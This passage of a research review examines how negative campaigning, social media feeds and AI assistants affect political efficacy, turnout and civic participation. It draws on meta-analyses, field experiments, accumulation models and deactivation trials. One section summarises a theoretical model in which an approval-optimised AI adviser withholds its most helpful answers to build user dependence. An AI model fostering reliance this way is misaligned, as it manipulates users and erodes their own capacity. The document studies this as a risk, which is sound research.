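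By mid-2006 the literature contained 111 studies, up from 52 in late 1998. Lau and colleagues wrote to about 275 scholars to ask for further studies, including unpublished ones, since researchers often don't publish studies that find no effect. They included only findings that compared negative ads or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. They converted all the findings to differences in standard deviations, gave larger studies more weight and corrected for unreliable measurement. The table gives their averages for the outcomes closest to civic agency. A negative number means that negative campaigning was associated with a lower score.

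| Outcome | Findings | People | Average before adjustment (SD) | Average after adjustment (SD) | Distinguishable from zero after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the campaign | 15 | 15,947 | +0.05 | +0.07 | Yes |
| Intended turnout | 21 | 41,826 | −0.08 | −0.02 | No |
| Actual turnout | 36 | 163,370 | −0.01 | +0.03 | Yes |
| Political efficacy | 21 | 22,516 | −0.05 | −0.04 | Yes |
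| Trust in government | 11 | 10,134 | −0.07 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Public mood | 10 | 5,334 | −0.15 | −0.04 | No |

Lau and colleagues combined all 57 turnout findings and got an adjusted average of +0.02 SD, which they could not distinguish from zero. They found that neither a few huge studies nor multiple analyses of the same elections had much effect on the results. The demobilization hypothesis therefore has no general support in this literature. The small rise in "actual" turnout calls for some caution, because many of those studies relied on self-reports, which can rise with interest in politics even if turnout does not.

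The fall in efficacy was small, at 0.04 SD, or roughly one person in 25 answering a point lower on a five-point scale. But the findings on efficacy, trust and mood were overwhelmingly negative, while those on turnout fell on both sides of zero.

Most studies of belief change would have missed this fall in efficacy. Negative campaigning had no reliable effect on vote choice, with adjusted averages of −0.02 SD for the intention to vote for the attacker and −0.04 SD for actual votes. People did think somewhat worse of the candidate under attack, and worse of the attacker as well. These studies therefore show that efficacy can fall without a detectable change in vote choice or turnout, but not that it can fall while every belief stays the same.

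### How much weight the efficacy result can bear

The 21 efficacy findings come from only 15 studies, because several measured internal and external efficacy separately. Answers from the same people are not independent evidence, so the average is probably less certain than its small standard error of 0.01 suggests. Some of the studies were also limited, including an experiment with 69 children aged 8 to 13. It reported no effect on either kind of efficacy, and Lau and colleagues entered both results as zero.

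The unweighted average of the findings listed in the appendix is about −0.08 SD for the six experiments and −0.02 SD for the nine surveys. Most of the experiments questioned people soon after they had watched or read the ads, when any effect should be largest. The surveys covered real campaigns but measured who had seen which ads much less precisely, and such errors usually push an estimated effect towards zero. The true effect of a whole campaign could therefore be larger or smaller than −0.04 SD. Lau and colleagues called the long-run implications "fairly alarming", but hardly any of the studies they pooled tracked people's efficacy after the campaign ended.

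The unit of measurement is less exact than it looks. In an experiment, an effect in SD is simply the difference between two groups. Many of the surveys instead related efficacy to the amount of negative advertising in an area, with no separate groups to compare. For these, Lau and colleagues used the formula

*d* = 2*t* / √*df*,

where *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and *df* is roughly the number of respondents. A survey of 2,500 people with a *t* of −1, well within the range of chance, becomes 2 × (−1) / 50, or −0.04 SD. The formula puts all the studies on one scale, but the result no longer corresponds to any particular number of ads. Nobody can read the pooled figure as the effect of one ad, or of one campaign.

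It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from negative ads. Many of the studies compared them with positive ads, so the same difference could appear if positive ads raised efficacy slightly and negative ads had no effect. Ruling this out requires a comparison group that sees no political ad. Daniel Stevens ran an online experiment with such a group during the 2000 presidential election and found external efficacy 0.17 SD lower after a single negative ad, though the 492 participants were not a random sample.

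The strongest hint of a cumulative effect is that efficacy, trust and satisfaction fell further in studies where people had seen more negative ads, as one would expect if each ad did a little damage. But Lau and colleagues combined the three outcomes for this test, and the studies they compared differed in many other ways. They also do not report the effect of each additional ad.

John Geer, a political scientist who has written in defence of negative campaigning, suggested that news coverage might be responsible instead of the ads, and Lau and colleagues take the idea seriously. Attack ads do attract journalists. The most famous, Lyndon Johnson's 1964 spot of a girl counting daisy petals before a nuclear explosion, ran once as a paid ad, and all three networks then featured it in their news programmes. Ansolabehere and Iyengar tested coverage directly, using stories in which a CNN reporter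 replayed a presidential ad and labelled its false or misleading claims. Among independents who watched a newscast with such a story, 29% had high confidence in government, compared with 38% of those who saw a human-interest story instead. The efficacy of Republicans and Democrats did not change significantly.

That result fits Geer's suggestion but does not confirm it. The stories contained the ads, so viewers saw both. The outcome, confidence in government, is also closer to trust than to efficacy. A better test would compare people who saw only an ad with people who saw only a report about it. The distinction between ads and coverage would matter for a social media feed, where removing paid attacks would leave the posts about them in place.

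### Tests of turnout since 2007

Field experiments with real campaigns have mostly failed to find demobilization. Arceneaux and Nickerson ran two during the 2004 election, one among young undecided voters in Minnesota and one among minority voters in Los Angeles. In both, according to Lau and colleagues' summary, turnout differed by 0.01 SD or less between negative and positive messages. In an earlier trial in Florida, David Niven sent registered voters up to three mailings critical of their mayor. Turnout was 27% among people who received none, 30% with one, 34% with two and 36% with three. Some of that rise may have come from reminding people of the election, which a positive mailing would also have done.

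In *Negative campaigning, fundraising, and voter turnout*, Barton, Castillo and Petrie separated the effect of a message's tone from the effect of receiving a message at all. They worked with two Democratic candidates for a county legislature in 2010. Five months before the election, some of the candidates' partisans received a letter praising the candidate, some received a letter criticising the opponent, and some received nothing. A separate group of voters had confirmed that the first letter came across as positive and the second as negative. According to official records, people who got the negative letter were 3.8 percentage points more likely to vote than those who got the positive one.

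Turnout among people who got the negative letter was not significantly different from turnout among those who got no letter. In one of the two districts, the positive letter had lowered turnout. The researchers were not certain why praise would keep supporters at home, and two local races are little evidence for a general rule. Without the group that got no letter, however, they would have wrongly concluded that the negative letter raised turnout. The same mistake is possible in any study that compares only two kinds of message.

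Television ads may work differently. *Disentangling the Effects of Ad Tone on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice* (Gordon, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) studied the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Because campaigns choose where to advertise, the researchers looked for factors that influenced the amount of advertising but should not affect voters directly. They found that positive ads raised turnout, while negative ads were better at shifting the candidates' relative vote shares. If so, a study comparing the two could find lower turnout with negative ads even if those ads discouraged nobody from voting.

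Accounts of this paper conflict. An online summary headed *Disentangling Ad Tone Effects on Voter Turnout and Candidate Choice* extends the data to 2016 and credits negative ads with mobilising voters. The journal's abstract and the lead author's university page both describe data from the earlier elections and credit positive ads instead, so their version is more reliable. It is unclear whether the online summary reflects an earlier draft or is wrong.

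Evidence from Germany suggests that negative campaigning raises turnout. In *Negative campaigning and electoral mobilization*, Maier, Stier and Dian (2025) compared constituencies in 13 state elections, using official returns and surveys of the candidates. They predict turnout 2.5 points higher where the overall campaign was very negative than where it was mild, and 3.3 points higher where local candidates attacked a great deal. Because the study compares places, it has the same weakness as the Senate data, though the bias probably runs in the opposite direction. Ansolabehere and Iyengar found that the closeness of a race was the best single predictor of its tone, and close races also tend to have higher turnout.

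The most direct test on social media is *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), which covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. For six weeks, randomly chosen groups of these users saw no political ads in their feeds. The researchers detected no effect on turnout, other political participation, political knowledge, polarisation or the perceived legitimacy of the election, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

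This result counts against the idea that paid political ads on these platforms change behaviour within a few weeks. It is less informative about negativity, because the trial removed every kind of political ad, and the most common kind asked for donations. Most presidential ads went to people who already supported the party. Users also still saw political posts from friends and from news outlets they followed. The abstract does not list efficacy among the outcomes.

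### Opposite effects can cancel

An average effect of zero may mean that negative campaigning does not affect turnout, or that it brings some people to the polls and keeps others away. Suppose that 60% of an electorate are partisans and 40% are independents. If attacks raise partisans' turnout by 2 percentage points and lower independents' by 3, total turnout changes by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 points, but independents become a smaller share of voters.

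Lau and colleagues found signs that negative campaigns stimulate partisans and put independents off, but only nine studies allowed the comparison, and the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, a paper on the programme of an April 2026 conference, describes an experiment on attack ads in Virginia's 2025 election for governor that tests whether the ads mobilise partisans and demobilise independents.

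The same person may also react differently at different times. In *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, Krupnikov argues that attacks help undecided voters by giving them reasons to reject a candidate. Once a voter has chosen, an attack on her candidate gives her a reason to stay at home. In survey data from the 2000 election, people who saw negative ads after making their choice became less likely to say they would vote, while those who saw them earlier did not. Across media markets, early negativity raised turnout and late negativity lowered it. Krupnikov also ran experiments, which strengthen the survey evidence because people who decide early differ from people who decide late. If the argument is right, studies that add up the negative ads of a whole campaign combine ads that raise turnout with ads that lower it.

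The best evidence of effects in opposite directions comes from *The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022), a trial with two million voters in five battleground states during the 2020 presidential campaign. For eight months, a progressive organisation sent most of them social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, an average of 754 impressions each, while a randomly chosen group received none. The effect on overall turnout was −0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

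The fall among Trump leaners alone could be chance, and only the 0.7-point difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The researchers also added this comparison to their plan after seeing data on early voting, though before having the final turnout figures. Even so, few other studies of advertising combine random assignment with such a long campaign, and the result shows how small these effects may be. The ads mixed attacks with support for Biden, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of tone.

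### Why a null result on turnout leaves efficacy open

Efficacy can fall without a visible change in turnout because it has only a limited influence on voting. Suppose that people whose efficacy is 1 SD higher are 10 points more likely to vote, and that efficacy causes the whole difference. A fall of 0.04 SD would then lower turnout by 0.4 points. Aggarwal and colleagues could have detected that drop with two million voters, but a survey of a few thousand people could not. In Lau and colleagues' pooled results, the standard error for actual turnout was 0.01 SD, or about half a point when 60% of people vote, which is larger than the 0.4-point drop.

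Attacks can also give people a reason to vote while lowering their efficacy. A woman who sees a month of ads calling a candidate dangerous may vote to stop him and come home more convinced that politicians don't care what people like her think. In seven of the 15 studies that measured efficacy, at least one measure of turnout or intention to vote rose while at least one measure of efficacy fell. One of them, by Deborah Brooks and John Geer, used ads for invented congressional candidates. Compared with positive ads, rude attacks raised the intention to vote by 0.09 SD and lowered external efficacy by 0.05 SD. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance in any one study, but they show why a researcher cannot infer one outcome from the other.

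The effect on efficacy was easy to overlook for a long time because few researchers had measured it. In *The Effects of Negative Political Advertisements*, the first version of their meta-analysis, Lau, Sigelman and colleagues (1999) concluded that negative ads did not seem especially harmful to the political system, but they had too few findings on efficacy, trust or public mood to test any of them. Eight years later they had enough, and they dropped that conclusion but kept the one about turnout.

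## How small effects accumulate, fade and escape short studies

Most experiments on negative campaigning measured efficacy once, soon after people had seen an ad or two, but people use feeds and AI assistants every day for years. Each month's use might have an effect far too small to notice, and how much that effect mattered would depend on how much of it lasted into the next month.

### Adding up small effects

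The simplest model of a slow effect needs two numbers. One is β, the effect that each month of exposure adds. The other is persistence, ρ, the share of the existing effect that survives from one month to the next. After one month the effect is β. After two it is β + ρβ, because part of the first month's effect is still there, and after three it is β + ρβ + ρ²β. After *T* months the sum is

β(1 − ρ^T) / (1 − ρ).

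As the months pass, ρ^T shrinks towards zero and the effect approaches a ceiling of β / (1 − ρ). At the ceiling, fading removes as much each month as new exposure adds.

Suppose heavy use of a feed lowers external efficacy by 0.005 SD a month, and 95% of the accumulated fall survives each month. The fall is then about 0.010 SD after two months, 0.046 after twelve and 0.084 after thirty-six. It levels off at 0.10 SD, which is equivalent to about one person in ten answering a point lower on a five-point scale. If only half survived each month, the fall would level off at 0.01 SD and reach three-quarters of that within two months.

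These numbers are only illustrative. The model helps researchers work out which slow effects a short study could have missed, but it is not evidence that feeds or assistants reduce civic agency. It applies equally to benefits, such as an assistant that makes people slightly more confident each month.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose a trial randomly assigns *n* people to each of two groups and compares their average efficacy in SD. The difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, chance would push the estimate below the line half the time. To detect an effect 80% of the time, the conventional target for a study's power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in all. Setting the effect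 *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, rounds the number up to 16 to make the rule easy to remember. The table applies this rule to the imaginary feed.

| Months of exposure | Effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 165,000 |
| 12 | 0.046 | 7,400 |
| 36 | 0.084 | 2,200 |

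A study needs about 9,800 people per group to detect an effect of 0.04 SD, which is the pooled estimate of how much negative campaigning lowers efficacy. The imaginary feed would take ten months to produce an effect of that size.

A trial with 10,000 people per group would be large for political science, but it would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the two-month effect. If the estimate were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.028 to +0.028 SD. With ρ at 0.95, the ceiling is about ten times the two-month effect, so this result would be compatible with an eventual fall or rise of up to 0.28 SD. The same result would rule out eventual changes much larger than 0.04 SD if ρ were 0.5, because the ceiling would then be only a third larger than the two-month effect. A null result from a short trial can therefore be strong evidence against a slow effect, but only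 if there is good reason to think persistence is low.

Researchers can reduce the required sample by asking everyone the same questions before the trial starts. Much of the variation in final scores comes from differences that already existed, and a baseline measure allows researchers to subtract it. According to the documentation for pwrss, a software package for power calculations, this multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in final scores that the baseline predicts. The required sample is multiplied by 1 − *R*². If scores a year apart correlate at 0.48, *R*² is 0.23 and the required sample falls from 9,800 people to about 7,500. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls to 5,000. The correlation is higher over short periods, but the two-month study would still need about 89,000 people per group at 0.68, the figure Groskurth and colleagues found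 for external efficacy after three to four weeks in the United Kingdom.

Testing whether effects add up is harder still, because researchers must distinguish the effect of two doses from the effect of one. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried this with news articles about legalising marijuana. They randomly assigned people to read an article from Fox News, one from MSNBC or one about grocery shopping, and did so again a week later. Two partisan articles had no reliably larger effect on opinions than one, but with nine combinations of articles and fewer than 150 people in each, the estimates were too imprecise to be very informative. The researchers calculated that even a three-group version would need about 12,000 people to detect the effect of a second Fox article that was as effective as the first.

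### What stopping can show

Many experiments on social media remove exposure. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for a few weeks and compare them with people who keep using it. The comparison measures recovery from exposure, which may be much slower than people expect.

Suppose that users of the imaginary feed have reached the ceiling, a fall of 0.10 SD. Five weeks is about 1.15 months, and 0.95^1.15 is 0.94, so people who stop for five weeks recover only about 6% of what they lost. Their efficacy is 0.006 SD higher than that of people who carried on. The researchers would need nearly half a million people in each group to detect that difference.

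The trial also cannot measure how much harm had built up before it began. If *E* is the accumulated effect at the start, people who stopped have ρ^k × *E* left after *k* months. People who carried on have the same remainder plus β(1 − ρ^k) / (1 − ρ) from the new exposure. The remainder cancels when researchers compare the two groups, so the result would be the same whether users had already lost 0.02 SD or 0.10 SD. For users still below the ceiling, part of the difference is further harm avoided rather than recovery.

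An irreversible loss is a bigger problem for this design. Suppose a woman stopped visiting the advice centre when she got an assistant, and the centre has since closed. She can't go back to it during five weeks without the assistant. If participants have lost civic agency in this way and will lose no more, those who stop using the assistant and those who carry on will score equally low, and the estimated effect will be zero.

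### Slow effects that do not follow the model

The model assumes that each month adds the same amount, but people may get used to what they see. If the monthly effect starts at 0.005 SD and becomes 20% weaker every month, with ρ still at 0.95, the total after two months is 0.009 SD, almost the same as without habituation. It peaks at 0.017 SD after about nine months and falls to 0.005 SD by the end of the third year, compared with 0.084 SD in the original model. No affordable study could tell the two cases apart after two months, although the effect after three years is sixteen times as large without habituation. Extrapolating from a short study could therefore exaggerate a slow effect as easily as miss it.

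When people act only above a threshold of confidence, their confidence can fall for a long time before their behaviour changes. A woman might keep writing to her councillor as long as she thinks she has at least a 10% chance of a useful reply. Her estimate could fall from 30% to 11% without changing what she does, and then another small drop would make her stop. A study that counted letters would find no effect until then, which is a reason to measure people's sense of efficacy as well.

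Thresholds can also apply to whole communities. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who decide whether to check an AI's answers, learn from the results and watch other users. Seeing others rely on the AI makes them check less. The simulated population may continue to rely on the AI mainly when it is right, or unchecked reliance may spread and reinforce itself. The simulation supports claims about the direction of these influences, but not about their size in any real town. If reliance spreads this way, a trial that assigns individuals within one community would understate the effect, because the control group would learn from the same neighbours.

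Some effects occur in only one direction. In an experiment on X, switching the ranked feed on shifted users' political opinions, but switching it off had no comparable effect. A researcher who tested only switching it off might conclude that the feed had no effect.

A cohort effect occurs when people who grow up under new conditions differ from their elders and stay different. Someone who turns 18 with an assistant available may never learn to write an objection herself. Her own ability has not declined, so a panel study would find no within-person effect, but average ability would fall as her generation replaced older ones. *Is Voting Habit Forming?* (Coppock and Green, 2016) cites evidence of an earlier cohort effect in voting, in which American women who reached adulthood before they gained the vote in 1920 continued to vote at lower rates long afterwards.

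### How long effects on voting last

The best experimental evidence on ρ comes from turnout, because official records let researchers follow the same voters for years at little cost. *Voting may be habit forming*, by Gerber, Green and Shachar, reports the first direct test, which involved 25,200 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Before the November 1998 election, randomly chosen voters received a canvasser's visit, up to three postcards, or both, while a control group received nothing. The researchers then checked who voted in 1998 and in the city elections a year later.

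J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Voting and Habit Formation in the United States* that assigning people to a visit raised turnout by 3 percentage points in 1998 and 1.1 points in 1999. Sending three postcards raised it by 1.5 points in 1998 and 1.9 points in 1999. Taken separately, these estimates suggest that about a third of the visit's effect remained and that the postcards' effect grew, which shows how imprecise they are. Overall, about half of the 1998 effect remained after a year, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.94 a month, close to the value in the imaginary example.

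If the visit affected the 1999 vote only by getting people to vote in 1998, the surviving share (the later effect divided by the earlier one) is also the effect of voting once on the chance of voting again. By this calculation, people who voted in 1998 because of the visit were 47 percentage points more likely to vote in 1999 than they would otherwise have been.

Later experiments found much less persistence at first, followed by very slow decline. Coppock and Green followed up a Michigan experiment that covered 180,002 households before the August 2006 primary. The most effective letter listed the voting records of the recipients and their neighbours, and promised an updated list after the election. It raised turnout by 8.3 points. Across all the letters, they estimate that 13.5% of the effect remained in the August 2008 primary, 12.6% in August 2010 and 8.9% in August 2012. Assuming a constant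 rate within each period, ρ would be 0.92 over the first two years and 0.99 over the next four. The percentages have standard errors of about 3.6 points, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a constant ρ seems to be a poor fit for an effect that mostly disappears within two years and then fades much more slowly.

The Michigan letters also had little lasting influence outside primaries. Turnout rose in the November 2006 general election, but Coppock and Green found no significant effect in later November elections. People seem to form a habit of voting in a particular kind of election. Someone who stopped writing to her councillor because of an assistant might therefore keep voting as before.

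Young people's voting habits may last much longer. Coppock and Green used voter files from 17 states to compare Americans who turned 18 just before an election with those who turned 18 just after it. People born a few days apart should be alike in most ways, except that only some could vote. Across 384 estimates, the effect of voting in that first election on later turnout weakened by less than one percentage point per decade, and the effect of having been able to vote in 1992 was still detectable in 2012. *Measuring the Habit-forming Effects of Voting* (2015), their own summary of the research, puts the average effect of voting once at about 10 percentage points.

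These studies all concern gains, while the main worry about AI-curated media is a loss. *Habit Formation in Voting* (Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl, 2016) provides evidence on losses by using rain, which keeps some people at home on election day. In county data on presidential elections from 1952 to 2012, a 1-point fall in turnout at one election lowered turnout at the next by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The researchers suspect that social influence adds to the effect of habit, since people may stay at home because their neighbours do. This social effect would also matter for civic agency.

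Compulsory voting provides the strongest evidence against lasting habits. *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) covers the Swiss canton of Vaud from 1900 to 1970, where voting was compulsory for part of that period. The rule raised turnout in federal referendums by 30 percentage points, but the gain disappeared quickly once the rule ended. *Compulsory Voting and Political Participation* reports the same pattern in Austrian border municipalities, where turnout rose by 3.5 points and then returned to its earlier level. When Flanders ended compulsory voting in 2024, participation fell by almost 26 points, according to *Abolishing Compulsory Voting*.

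If voting were habit-forming whatever the reason for it, these compulsory voting rules should have had a large lasting effect. The Austrian study suggests that compulsion crowds out people's own motives for voting, so they have less reason to continue once it is no longer required. Whether participation persists may therefore depend on why people took part. This would also apply to a rise in petitions that occurred only because an assistant made them effortless.

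### How long persuasion and efficacy last

Changes of opinion usually fade much faster than changes in turnout. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, matched records of television advertising with surveys from the 2000 presidential campaign. Half of the persuasive effect of ads disappeared in about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In races for governor and Congress, half disappeared in one or two days. Coppock (2017) found slower decay in 18 survey experiments. About half of the average effect remained after ten days, and new information had more lasting effects than a new framing of an issue.

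The table converts these results, and those on turnout, into monthly persistence, as if each effect had faded at a constant rate.

| Evidence | Share remaining | Implied monthly ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Ads in the 2000 campaign (Hill and colleagues) | Half after 4 days | Below 0.01 |
| Survey experiments (Coppock) | Half after 10 days | 0.12 |
| Turnout in Michigan primaries (Coppock and Green) | 13.5% after 2 years | 0.92 |
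| Turnout in New Haven (Gerber and colleagues) | About half after 1 year | 0.94 |
| Turnout after rain (Fujiwara and colleagues) | 60% to 100% after 4 years | 0.99 to 1.00 |

If effects on efficacy faded as quickly as the effects of ads, they could hardly build up into a slow decline, and a study lasting a few weeks would capture nearly all of the harm. But Hill and colleagues point out that a constant flow of communication can sustain short-lived effects, so they can still do harm while exposure continues. Their example is uncivil political discourse. They cite an experiment by Mutz and Reeves in which rude exchanges on television lowered political trust, though it had recovered by a follow-up survey. If someone sees such exchanges every day, their trust may never have time to recover.

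The small part that lasts can also add up. Hill and colleagues attribute about half of the advertising effects that survived to election day in 2000 to ads from the final week, and the other half to what remained from the previous five weeks. But in a five-wave panel of 2,588 people, *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* found that three messages about climate change persuaded no more people than one, contrary to the simple model. Their effect lasted longer at first, with 83% remaining after a week, compared with 32% for a single message. By eight weeks that advantage had gone.

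The available figures for efficacy measure its stability rather than how long an effect on it lasts. In Alscher and Costa's study of German pupils, the yearly figures were 0.36 for external efficacy and 0.63 for internal, which would correspond to a monthly ρ of 0.92 and 0.96. But stability figures can make temporary effects look more persistent than they are. A confident pupil may still be confident a year later because the same parents and personality keep renewing her confidence, even if every passing influence on it fades within days.

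*Measuring Traits and States in Public Opinion Research* found that external efficacy depends partly on the situation. An influence that shifts only a person's current level of efficacy should fade as she returns to her usual level, while one that changes her usual level may last. To find out which kind of influence a feed has, researchers would have to change people's exposure to it, then measure their efficacy again months after the change ended.

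### When reliance itself grows

So far β has been a fixed property of the medium, but an AI assistant might respond to how much a user depends on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, analyses an adviser that can only talk. At any moment, a person follows its advice in a fraction ε of her decisions and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. After each round of advice, reliance becomes

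(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is there because someone who already follows most of the advice has little room to follow more.

If η is constant, this reduces to the accumulation model. The expression equals η + (1 − η − δ)ε, so β is η, ρ is 1 − η − δ, and the ceiling is η / (η + δ). When both η and δ are 0.01, reliance rises towards 50%. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals never changed, so a study of belief change would find no effect.

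Oberman then lets the adviser's messages vary. In each round, the adviser gives either the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. The second kind gets less approval at first, but he assumes that users who rely on the adviser rate its later answers more highly. In his numerical example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units in that round and raises reliance by up to 0.01. Each 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round, and each round counts for 95% as much as the one before it. Opening a 15-round session with such a message gains about 0.097 units in later rounds, less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102 units, which exceeds the loss. If the relationship never resets and reliance never fades, the adviser earns the most approval by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person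 follows about 47% of the advice, and only then giving the most helpful answers.

Three assumptions produce this result. First, approval rises with reliance. Oberman takes this as given, and without it the adviser would gain nothing by building dependence. Second, the adviser is optimised for approval over a long relationship. In the example, an adviser that gave each round less than about 91% of the weight of the previous one would never build reliance. Third, the person can only obey the advice or ignore it. She cannot use an explanation of a ballot measure to form her own objection. Helping her do so is how an assistant would be most likely to increase her civic agency.

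Oberman also makes the model too optimistic by holding a person's unaided ability constant, although he acknowledges that skills weaken with disuse. Greater reliance is not automatically a loss, and his index of disempowerment accounts for any help the adviser gives. The results are proofs about an idealised adviser, with no data from real users or about civic life.

The most useful result for empirical research is that the adviser's best policy can depend on how long the relationship lasts. A trial of an assistant that forgets each conversation could correctly find that it does not build reliance. If the company then added long-term memory and optimised the assistant for approval over years, β could change, and the earlier trial would be a poor guide to the new version, even if many people had taken part.

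## Experiments that pay people to stop using social media or AI

Researchers have trouble finding nonusers to introduce to social media and AI assistants, since so many people already use them. Deactivation experiments avoid this problem because they need only existing users.

### How the 2020 election trial worked

The largest of these experiments took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran it as two parallel trials, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, and published the results in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. From 31 August, Meta, which owns both platforms, placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. The researchers asked people who clicked whether they would accept $25 to stay off the platform for one week, and $150 to stay off for six weeks. Those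 who were willing answered a first survey in September. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

The researchers randomly assigned 27% of these people to stay off for six weeks and the other 73%, the control group, to stay off for only the first week. The trial therefore measured the effect of five extra weeks away. The control group was larger because six-week payments cost more. Since everyone lost access for a while and was paid for it, the two groups had similar reasons to finish the surveys and similar ideas about the study's purpose.

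Participants could log back in, but they lost the payment if they did. During the five weeks, 15% to 20% of the six-week group used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the control group, so use was roughly 83% lower. Because some participants kept using the platform, the researchers scaled up their results to estimate the effect of not using it at all. For example, a raw difference of 0.083 SD between the groups would become 0.083 / 0.83, or 0.10 SD.

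After the election, the researchers surveyed participants again and matched them to state voting records and public records of campaign donations. Meta paid for the study and employed some of the researchers, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on participants' mood, also analysed the data with standard non-experimental methods. Those estimates differed in unpredictable directions from the ones based on random assignment.

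### Less participation, mostly online

People who stayed off Facebook or Instagram took part in politics less. The researchers counted how many of six things each person reported doing: attending a protest or rally, giving money to a candidate or political organisation, signing an online petition, trying to persuade someone how to vote, posting about politics, and talking about politics with someone they knew. Staying off Facebook lowered the total by 0.167 SD, and staying off Instagram by 0.090 SD. If the SD were 1.5 activities, the Facebook effect would be a quarter of an activity per person.

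This is evidence against the idea that social media simply reduces participation. If feeds discouraged participation and that effect faded soon after people stopped using them, those who left should have become more active. The final survey's response rate was about 2 percentage points higher in the six-week group, so Allcott and colleagues removed the highest or lowest scorers from that group until the rates matched. Even under this demanding check, the group's participation was lower for both platforms.

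Most of the fall came from posting about politics and signing online petitions. Someone who can't log in to Facebook can't post there or see the petitions her friends share there. The platforms clearly provided opportunities to act, but people who lost those opportunities may have been just as ready to act as before.

Whether an online political act has influence depends on who receives it and how they respond. A petition to save a bus route may change a decision if it reaches the council before the vote and many of the signatures come from passengers. A post that forty friends scroll past probably won't, although it might prompt one of them to write a letter. The index counts a post and a donation equally, and the trial did not record how officials responded. The trial is good evidence that Facebook and Instagram increased political activity during the campaign, but it cannot show that they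 increased anyone's influence.

Neither platform had a detectable effect on turnout. The results ruled out changes larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and official records matched people's own reports. A fall in efficacy like the one associated with negative campaigning might lower turnout by only 0.4 points, which could easily go undetected.

The trial's eight primary outcomes did not include political efficacy. The closest was the perceived legitimacy of the election, which the researchers measured by asking, for example, whether elections are free of fraud and whether all adult citizens have an equal opportunity to vote. Someone can answer yes to both and still expect nothing from the winner. Overall, the results ruled out effects on perceived legitimacy larger than 0.04 SD. But among participants with above-median Facebook use, staying off raised perceived legitimacy,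 and it reduced political participation more than it did among lighter users. For heavy users, Facebook may therefore have increased participation while weakening faith in elections, much as attack ads may raise turnout while lowering efficacy. The result for heavy users comes from one of many subgroup comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

A few questions about efficacy would have been worth adding. The 95% confidence interval for Facebook's effect on political knowledge, −0.069 to +0.003 SD, implies a standard error of about 0.018. With similar precision, an efficacy scale would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.80 × 0.018, or 0.05 SD. That would be enough to detect an effect that appears within weeks, but not the slow decline in the earlier imaginary example, where five weeks away would restore only 0.006 SD.

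### Other elections and other countries

Two of the same lead researchers had run a smaller trial, starting with 2,897 Facebook users, before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024), a month without Facebook made its participants happier and less polarised, but also less politically engaged and less knowledgeable. Political activity therefore fell in both election campaigns. Views on issues became 0.10 SD less polarised in 2018, but the 2020 trial ruled out changes larger than 0.04 SD.

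Arceneaux and colleagues ran a trial with 2,246 Facebook users during the 2022 French presidential election. They offered about half of them €80 to leave Facebook until after the vote, and sent some of those people messages about checking information, staying civil and similar habits. They tested knowledge by asking participants whether each of 12 headlines was true or false. People who left without receiving the messages scored 0.07 SD lower than the control group on political headlines, but no lower on sport and entertainment. The messages seemed to help at first, but the benefit had gone by the final survey. Combining their result with those of earlier trials, Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that leaving Facebook lowers political knowledge by 0.09 SD.

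This is fairly consistent evidence that Facebook adds to political competence, but it covers only a small part of what civic agency requires. The tests mainly measured whether people recognised recent news, such as Amy Coney Barrett's appointment to the Supreme Court. The 2020 trial also suggests a trade-off. Staying off Facebook lowered news recognition scores by 0.098 SD, but may have made people slightly better (by 0.042 SD) at telling true stories from misinformation. That improvement was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

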